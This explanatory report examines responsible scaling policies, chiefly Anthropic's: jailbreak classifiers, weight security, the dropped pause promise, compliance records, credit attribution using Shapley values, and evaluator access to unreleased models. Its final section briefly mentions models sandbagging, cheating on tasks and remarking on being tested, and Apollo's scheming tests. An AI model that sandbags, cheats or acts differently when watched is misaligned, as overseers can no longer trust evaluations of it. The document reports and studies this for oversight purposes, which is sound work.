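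Citations have changed in the same way. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still links to METR's index of policies, but it now also links to the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, the British government's guidance, and publications from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Readers can no longer tell from these links which source mattered most to the company, if any did.

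A policy written before the law cannot have been a response to a duty already in force, though the company may have anticipated the law. Legal duty also doesn't explain promises that go beyond the legal minimum. These are easier to identify at Anthropic because it has a compliance framework for SB 53 as well as its RSP. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic kept revising the RSP after SB 53 took effect, reaching version 3.4 by November 2026. By then, however, the RSP no longer contained the implied promise to pause unilaterally.

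METR may also deserve some credit for the laws, since they require roughly the kind of document it proposed in 2023. Establishing that would take evidence of how the laws were written, such as drafts, consultation responses and legislators' own accounts. If METR did persuade California's legislators, that counts as one success, however many companies then had to publish a framework.

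## Did responsible scaling policies change what developers do?

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) changed what its staff worked on, most clearly in their work on defenses against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. There is much less evidence that an RSP would stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to stop. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff have written about the policy's failures as well as its successes.

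### How the policy produced jailbreak protections

Anthropic's early RSPs sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company first activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, mainly because the model might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

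Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy, believes that researchers prioritized these classifiers largely because the RSP required resistance to jailbreaks. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep them cheap to run, and update them whenever those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy, had different managers, and disagreed about what was dangerous.

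Anthropic's RSP gave staff a public goal that the company's leaders had endorsed. A Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that could weaken the protections and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, some staff would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority and others would not, and the models would have stayed easy to jailbreak because many things have to go right at once. Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

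Karnofsky's account of how a published policy came to affect ordinary decisions is plausible, though he helped to invent RSPs and now works for Anthropic. The company likewise credits its RSP with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards. Even Oliver Habryka, who considers RSPs a mistake, guessed that the policy's priorities were responsible for 15% to 20% of the work at Anthropic. The protections also fit Karnofsky's account, since the strongest classifiers cover a narrow set of uses that the policy singled out. A company that simply wanted safer models might have spread its effort over more topics, and Karnofsky isn't sure that this would have been worse.

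Some other companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons, which Anthropic sees as a sign that its example worked. Most developers might also have built similar classifiers anyway once their models became capable enough in biology. In that case, the RSP made Anthropic's protections earlier and stronger but was not the only possible reason to have them.

The protections have not always worked as intended either. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

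### Mixed results on security

The RSP also led to a concerted effort to protect Anthropic's model weights from theft. Karnofsky worries that more mundane fixes suffered, but he approves of the extra security capacity it created. He also thinks investing in egress bandwidth controls was reasonable, though debatable. These controls limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model.

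Part of the trouble was that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover them. Karnofsky believes the company would probably have met the standard under this easier interpretation without the bandwidth controls.

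On May 14, 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard had to protect against. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many users getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to comply with it.

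Anthropic had also committed in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to have tests for the next level ready in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups.

### Thresholds that nobody could apply with confidence

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic found this far harder than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have released stronger models before the results are in.

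Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. However, METR, Karnofsky and Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company that is unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold makes a weak case to them.

The uncertainty did more harm at the higher thresholds, where the required safeguards were far more burdensome. Staff generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. The think tank RAND had described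 the most demanding security standard as "currently not possible".

Anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have been calling for something extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions, but outsiders have little way to check, because the decisions had become matters of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

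METR intended the threat of a pause to make companies prepare. At Anthropic, the threat seems to have worked best when the required safeguards were difficult but achievable. When they were unachievable, it mainly gave people a reason not to conclude that a model was dangerous.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no such general commitment. It instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

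| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied promise to pause, with an exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards | Promise to delay in two specified situations |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections required | ASL-3 protections kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended to the whole industry |
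| Automated AI research | Case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Safety goals to pursue, once a model can fit two years of progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. One careless competitor with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic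 also expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, though this effort need not include a delay. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

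The new documents are meant to apply pressure in other ways. The Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments but promises to grade itself on. The Risk Reports cover the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company is going ahead. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic's own leaders or trustees judged that the public version left out information a researcher would need. Since April 2026, Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one.

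Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a careful developer who stops alone may leave frontier development to careless ones. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He thinks that no frontier developer would slow down much because of such a policy, and that it was therefore better to admit this early than to abandon the promise once it began to matter.

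In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, Williams and Freund cautiously favored the new policy, though their first reaction had been rather negative. They still thought that weakening its promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have brought more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the danger. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise without the reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment it would not keep. They wanted more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, and objected that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself. They also noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought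 the promise to pause was binding.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that METR's Chris Painter liked the new policy's emphasis on transparent risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. He thought the policy showed that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities.

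### Anthropic's conduct since the change

The early results are better than a skeptic would expect from the policy's wording. Anthropic has published two Risk Reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so critics can say which one they reject. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections.

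METR had also reviewed the February report's argument that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Inviting this kind of outside criticism would have been much riskier for Anthropic under the old policy.

Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. Anthropic itself set this goal and judged that it had met it.

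On November 30, Anthropic held back a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

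The RSP probably did not force this delay. Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking, and its two promises to delay concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic chose to delay without having committed to do so in a case like this. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company's people matter more than the wording of its policy, and it weakens any claim that METR's original if-then design caused the delay.

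### The dispute over whether RSPs were worth the effort

Version 3 revived an old argument about strategy on LessWrong, the discussion site Habryka runs. He recalled that around 2023 some people, including him, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that regulation should slow it directly. Others thought policymakers and company staff were not ready to hear this, but might agree to slow down later if dangerous capabilities appeared. Under this second plan, METR and Apollo Research would build tests for those capabilities, and people inside companies and governments would secure commitments to slow down if they were found. Habryka called the plan a huge waste of resources. He thought it had taken most of the field's resources and, by 2026, had produced neither clear tests nor lasting commitments.

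Karnofsky and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, answered Habryka. They disagreed with him partly about facts, including what the plan had achieved. Habryka wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments, and that the few that did anything similar regretted it. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, since Anthropic's 2023 policy contained such commitments and sixteen companies accepted something close to them at Seoul. It is more plausible as a claim about commitments that survive once they become hard to keep. Karnofsky agrees that no government has come close to requiring a pause at a given capability. But he thinks the broader practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match has changed companies' behavior considerably, and he sees significant traces of RSPs in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

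They also disagreed about the politics. Karnofsky saw almost no political appetite for slowing AI down. Habryka pointed to proposals in Congress to halt the building of data centers, and to SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. He thought these came closer to succeeding than any law that included capability tests. Neither man could point to a law that slows AI development. Johnson reports that in November Anthropic urged federal pauses in AI training, but this shows only a change in one developer's position, not agreement among lawmakers.

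A third factual question is how much of the field's talent and funding went to RSPs. Habryka estimated that about 60% had shifted to RSPs and similar plans. Karnofsky replied that testing models had attracted more resources than RSPs at nearly every point, and was useful without them. Barnes said METR aimed to work out how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that the world is not taken by surprise. She remembered this aim as fairly constant, but allowed that she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. They also argued over how much of the field's technical talent METR had absorbed. If Barnes is right, a donor who supported METR in 2023 mostly paid for knowledge about AI systems, which kept its value when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. But many donors and recruits were persuaded by a plan that then failed if Habryka is right.

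The three would still disagree about other things if they settled all of this, because they have different goals. Habryka judges a regulation mainly by how much it slows AI progress now and makes further slowing easier later. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of harm to a company's business. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons without slowing AI progress are a good result by Karnofsky's standard but nearly irrelevant by Habryka's. Barnes wants METR to be neutral and to explain rather than persuade, so she would not judge METR by either man's policy goals.

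Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about the timing of a pause than their tone suggests. Karnofsky thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point the original RSP implied. Habryka said he had never been arguing for a sudden pause in 2023, and that his ideal stopping point would have been roughly the level of capabilities he expected in early 2027. He supports acting earlier because he believes early restrictions make later ones easier to obtain, a political claim that evidence could in principle settle.

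Karnofsky fairly objected that Habryka was comparing one specific proposal, RSPs, with every kind of direct regulation, from liability to taxes on computer chips. Karnofsky wanted to compare RSPs with an equally specific campaign to slow AI down, or the whole practice of testing and safeguards with everything on Habryka's list. RSPs look better in either comparison, though still not good if the only goal is to slow AI down.

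### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

Ratings of safety policies mostly measure how good the promises are, so they don't show whether the policies changed what developers do. A company can fully follow a vague policy and still score badly. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated companies in 2025 on how they identify, analyze, reduce and govern risks. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and no company was rated better than "weak".

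Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed scoring scheme to assess public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept the eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. Because the study counted only what companies disclosed, a company that got zero may have had good security, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it had kept the promise.

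For RSPs in particular, some of the most specific evidence is a confession. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.
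- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the promised safety margin, a factor of six in effective compute.

Anthropic judged that none of these had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is believable for a delay of three days. Its next changes to the policy are more telling. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that can rewrite its policy can usually comply with it. A clean record would therefore show little unless somebody also tracked the revisions. Version 3 provides for an outside review of compliance about once a year, which covers procedures and not results.

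The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government. It weighted emissions by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and type of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that did not, and afterwards they reduced their emissions more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the lack of any real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

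Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants whose owners did not.

The parallel with Responsible Care is strongest for companies that published an AI safety framework because governments or competitors expected one. Like early members of Responsible Care, they gained a respectable label and faced little risk of punishment for doing nothing more. The parallel is weaker for Anthropic in 2023, which wrote its own policy before there was a group of companies to join and employed people who wanted the policy to work. An average across many companies also doesn't rule out a large effect at one of them.

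Researchers studying the chemical industry could also compare members with many nonmembers, because factories had to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. AI developers report no comparable measure of catastrophic risk, and nearly all the leading ones now have a policy, so researchers could not use the same method to detect whether RSPs were failing in the way Responsible Care did.

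## Who deserves credit when several organizations claim the same change?

Often several organizations deserve credit, because a change can depend on more than one of them. METR, Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky and two governments have all claimed some part in the spread of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and all of their claims could be true. A donor who gives each claimant full credit will count the same change several times, but one who credits only organizations that nobody could have replaced may credit none of them.

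### The claims about RSPs

METR and Anthropic describe their roles on their websites, and Karnofsky described his when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The governments make their claim in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British government's press release on the Seoul commitments.

| Who claims credit | In their words | For what |
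|---|---|---|
| METR | "prototyped an approach"; many developers "have since adopted policies built on this idea" | Supplying the idea |
| Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* | "collaborated with METR to develop and pitch the basic idea" | Helping to develop and promote it |
| Anthropic | "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards" | Getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow |
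| British and South Korean governments | "secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies" | Extending the practice to a larger group |

These claims are compatible if each describes a different stage. METR and Karnofsky worked out the idea, Anthropic published the first policy based on it, two rivals followed, and governments then got more companies to promise their own policies. Anthropic named METR (then ARC Evals) as the originator in its 2023 announcement, which supports the first part of this sequence. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an outside account from the following month, also credited ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with a version of it.

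Anthropic's claim is the hardest to support, because it is about what caused other companies' decisions. METR's wording could be true even if every developer would have written a similar policy without METR. Anthropic's evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. But Google DeepMind took eight months, and the British government was asking for such policies in the meantime. The acknowledgments in the two companies' frameworks slightly favor METR. Anthropic's 2026 account of its influence does not mention METR.

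Karnofsky's claim about jailbreaks is also causal, but he is careful to credit only "something very much like the RSP", a kind of policy that Anthropic might have got from someone else or invented itself.

Statements about credit also depend on the audience. In its statement welcoming the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and added, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" probably refers to Anthropic's own wish, but a British official could quote the sentence as proof of the government's influence.

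The Seoul press release contains differing accounts of how the commitments came about. The British government wrote that it and South Korea had secured them. South Korea's minister said that companies had established them in collaboration with the two governments. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described them as a step toward wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI already had, and Amazon's David Zapolsky called them the culmination of a multi-year effort. METR's Beth Barnes praised the two governments' leadership and did not mention METR's proposal. That omission is weak evidence about METR's role, though, because people quoted in a government's press release usually praise the government. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a British official called the commitments evidence that Britain was driving the international conversation on AI safety.

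### Why counterfactual credit may not add up

An organization's counterfactual credit for a change is the part that would not have happened without it. When several organizations contribute to the same change, their counterfactual credit need not add up to 100%.

Suppose Anthropic's first RSP needed both METR's framework and the support of Anthropic's own safety staff. Removing either would have prevented the policy, so each gets full counterfactual credit and the total is 200%. Now suppose METR's post and the British government's request would each have been enough to make OpenAI publish its framework. OpenAI would still have published if only one had been missing, so neither gets any credit, even though OpenAI would not have published if both had been missing. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz invented it at about the same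 time, so the world would have had calculus even if one of them had not invented it, and each man's counterfactual credit is zero.

The history of RSPs is more complicated than either example. Anthropic drew on METR's framework, so its 2023 policy might not have existed without METR, at least in the same form, but METR could have published its post without Anthropic. METR therefore has a better claim than Anthropic to counterfactual credit for OpenAI's framework, unless the British request would have been enough by itself.

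### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides credit among the parties to a change so that their shares always add up to the whole. If the parties joined one at a time, each could be credited with whatever it added, but that amount would depend on who had joined earlier. A party's Shapley value is therefore the average of what it would add across every possible order of joining.

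With n parties there are n! possible orders. If v(G) is the value that a group G would produce by itself, and P is the group that arrived before party i, then:

share of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

For example, suppose a developer will adopt a new safety test only if its own safety staff push for it and at least one of two nonprofits, A and B, helps them. The three parties can join the effort in six different orders, and in each order one party completes the change by joining.

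| Order of arrival | Who completes the change |
|---|---|
| Staff, A, B | A |
| Staff, B, A | B |
| A, staff, B | Staff |
| B, staff, A | Staff |
| A, B, staff | Staff |
| B, A, staff | Staff |

The staff complete the change in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. Each nonprofit completes it in one order and gets 1/6. The staff's counterfactual contribution is 1, because the change would fail without them. Each nonprofit's is 0, because the change would still happen if only that nonprofit were missing. These figures also happen to add up to one, but they give the nonprofits no credit even though the staff needed help from at least one of them. Sempere gets the same Shapley shares for an organization with one job to fill and two equally qualified applicants.

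Each nonprofit's share falls quickly as more nonprofits can do the same work. If ten could do it, the staff would get 10/11 of the credit and each nonprofit would get 1/110, or less than 1%.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that adds nothing regardless of the order in which the parties join gets nothing, and credit from separate projects can be added together. An organization that only applauded a policy would get no credit for it, however prominent its applause.

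The calculation is difficult because it requires a value for every possible group of the parties, and outsiders observe only what happened with everyone present. Three parties can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten parties can form 1,024. It is already hard for a donor to guess what OpenAI would have done without METR. For this calculation, the donor must also guess what OpenAI would have done with METR but without Anthropic, with the British government alone, and so on.

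The shares also depend on whom the donor counts as a separate party. If the developer's managers must also approve the test, and the donor counts them separately from the staff, the staff and the managers get 5/12 each. The nonprofits get 1/12 each, half their previous shares, although they did the same work. Sempere describes a similar problem with an imaginary charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and gets 500,000 more people vaccinated in an Indian state. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each.

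### Should donors use Shapley values?

Sempere thinks credit should be divided using Shapley values, which split the total good among contributors, because donors who each try to maximize their own counterfactual credit can do less good together. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two small projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to the large project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project needed both gifts. Each would get credit for only 10 units by funding a small project, so they might choose the large one and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so donors maximizing those values would fund the small projects.

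The main objection is that a donor choosing the next grant needs to know its marginal effect, meaning what it will add given what everyone else will do. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gets 15 units. If she funds a small project, the world gets only 10, because the large project is still short of money. But her Shapley value is higher for the small project, so if she followed it, the world would get 5 fewer units. Sempere offers an informal proof that Shapley values lead to the best total when everybody follows them, but Alice can't make Bob follow them.

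The objection also applies to the two nonprofits. If B already has the money and staff to help the developer, a grant that lets A do the same work adds nothing, despite A's Shapley share of 1/6. If B has a 30% chance of failing and A is certain to succeed, the grant adds an expected 0.3 of the change, more than A's share. The donor needs to know how reliable B is and can't learn that from the Shapley value of a past success.

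Marginal reasoning can also fail, because A's donors may assume that B will do the work while B's donors assume that A will, and the developer then gets help from neither. Donors can avoid this by talking to each other, which is easier than estimating the value of 1,024 hypothetical groups.

Shapley values are better suited to looking back, for instance to divide a prize or check whether several grantees have claimed the same success. Even then, a donor should not compare one organization's Shapley credit with another's counterfactual credit. If four parties are all necessary to save a life, each can claim one life counterfactually but only a quarter of a life by Shapley value. An organization that switched from counterfactual to Shapley credit would look a quarter as cost-effective, even though its work had not changed.

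### OpenAI's restructuring

Several groups also claim credit for a change in OpenAI's plans. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its founding nonprofit would no longer control. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, in return for 20 concessions.

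According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Bonta told Fortune (2025), "We secured concessions". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that also works on catastrophic risks from AI, tells donors on its fundraising page that its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off" the original plan. LASST helped organize Not For Private Gain, a coalition that lobbied both attorneys general, and helped write a brief that the advocacy group Encode filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) points to lawsuits by Musk and others, which may have added to the pressure.

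Again, the claims are compatible. LASST says only that it helped. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, explained on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* podcast episode how the attorneys general had rejected the December plan and forced major concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) credits the attorneys general with winning the 20 concessions.

There is good evidence that the attorneys general influenced the October terms. Jennings made OpenAI's commitments a condition of not objecting, and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The May reversal is harder to attribute. OpenAI credited "civic leaders", which could mean almost anyone, and the two attorneys general. It still needed both officials' cooperation, so it had a reason to thank them whether or not they had changed its mind.

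Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before Not For Private Gain's letter of April 17, 2025, so the letter did not cause the review. But the letter came 18 days before OpenAI's reversal, early enough to have strengthened the officials' case. Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, met Bonta in May, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance*, so that meeting may have come too late to affect the reversal.

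The *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* names six sources of opposition, including LASST's coalition (Not For Private Gain), Public Citizen, Meta, and a group of Californian nonprofits. If the attorneys general were necessary and any one of the six would have been enough to prompt them, Shapley values would give the attorneys general 6/7 of the credit and the coalition 1/42, or about 2%. If the attorneys general would have acted without any petition, the coalition would get nothing. If they needed legal arguments that only the coalition could supply, it would get half. The list describes the coalition's legal arguments as the most rigorous of the six, which gives this last possibility some support. LASST would have to share any credit the coalition received with its other members.

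People also disagree about how much there is to take credit for. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, directors of the new corporation must put the mission first in safety decisions, and the nonprofit owns 26% of the company, up from the roughly 9% to 19% implied by earlier reports. But the nonprofit lost the direct control of the business and the right to govern artificial general intelligence that it had under OpenAI's previous structure. Weissman of Public Citizen, which had also opposed the plan, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". LASST's claim is therefore best understood as a claim to have helped prevent something worse.

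### How funders of advocacy handle shared credit

Foundations that pay for political campaigns have long faced the same problem. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) argues that no successful campaign is the work of a single organization, however many groups claim to have been decisive. It compares the campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gas emissions in the United States. Both were large, well funded and years in the making. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the emissions bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might be mostly luck.

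Teles illustrated this in a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, by comparing advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, from the viewpoint of a polluter hoping for an empty one. The advocates' preparation puts a bullet in the gun, but chance mostly decides when it fires. A group that wins may have had a terrible strategy, so donors who study only its victory can learn the wrong lesson.

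Teles and Schmitt advised funders to judge their grants together, over as long a period as possible, and to expect many failures. Judging grants together removes part of the credit problem, because a funder that supported both A and B in the earlier example doesn't have to divide credit between them. The developer would not have adopted the test without at least one of them, so the pair has a counterfactual contribution of 1 even though each nonprofit's is 0. The funder still has to decide whether it needs to keep paying for both.

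"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" recommends choosing among organizations by how well each one adapts and how much influence it has, rather than by trying to score its individual victories. This includes asking people in the field whom they listen to and trust. The paper warns that competitors tend to be too harsh, friends too generous, and advocates too impressed with their own importance. AI safety is a small field where these roles overlap. Karnofsky, for instance, is well informed about METR's effect on Anthropic but also has a stake in the matter.

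## What does early access to a model show about the evaluator that receives it?

Early access mainly shows that a developer trusts an evaluator with an unreleased model and considers its staff competent. It is weaker evidence that the evaluator influences the developer, and it doesn't show that the evaluator could test the model properly. METR pointed this out about its own earliest tests, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, when it was called ARC Evals.

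In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider these tests audits of either model, although some people had. It described them as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. The findings were not formally expected to inform release decisions, and METR did not have enough access for a proper evaluation.

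METR tested several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for particular tasks. It never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that METR would need to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities.

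METR's account is easy to believe, because an organization that wanted to impress donors could have left the misunderstanding uncorrected. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the 2023 tests as a "Partnership", the same label it gives to later tests done on much better terms.

### How the terms have changed

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. Terms of access have generally improved since the GPT-4 pilot, but unevenly. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its tests since 2024, shows that Apollo has often tested a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at some point in its training.

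| Model | Evaluator | Time allowed | Version tested | Visibility of reasoning | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | METR | — | Several early versions, not the final one | No hidden reasoning to see | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks before release | gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning traces | Answers to an "assurance checklist" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | A snapshot | — | — |
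| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Raw chain of thought | Setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Apollo Research | — | Sol, compared with earlier checkpoints | Apollo counted the model's remarks about being tested | — |
| Selected OpenAI models, from November 2026 | Apollo Research | Four months | Public and unreleased models, and checkpoints from training | Apollo will test whether it would reveal subversion | Training data, test results, monitoring records and talks with researchers |

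Being able to read a model's reasoning has helped METR with its evaluations. METR told its donors that an automated review of the reasoning of GPT-5 (specifically gpt-5-thinking, as METR's Lucas Sato later clarified) helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

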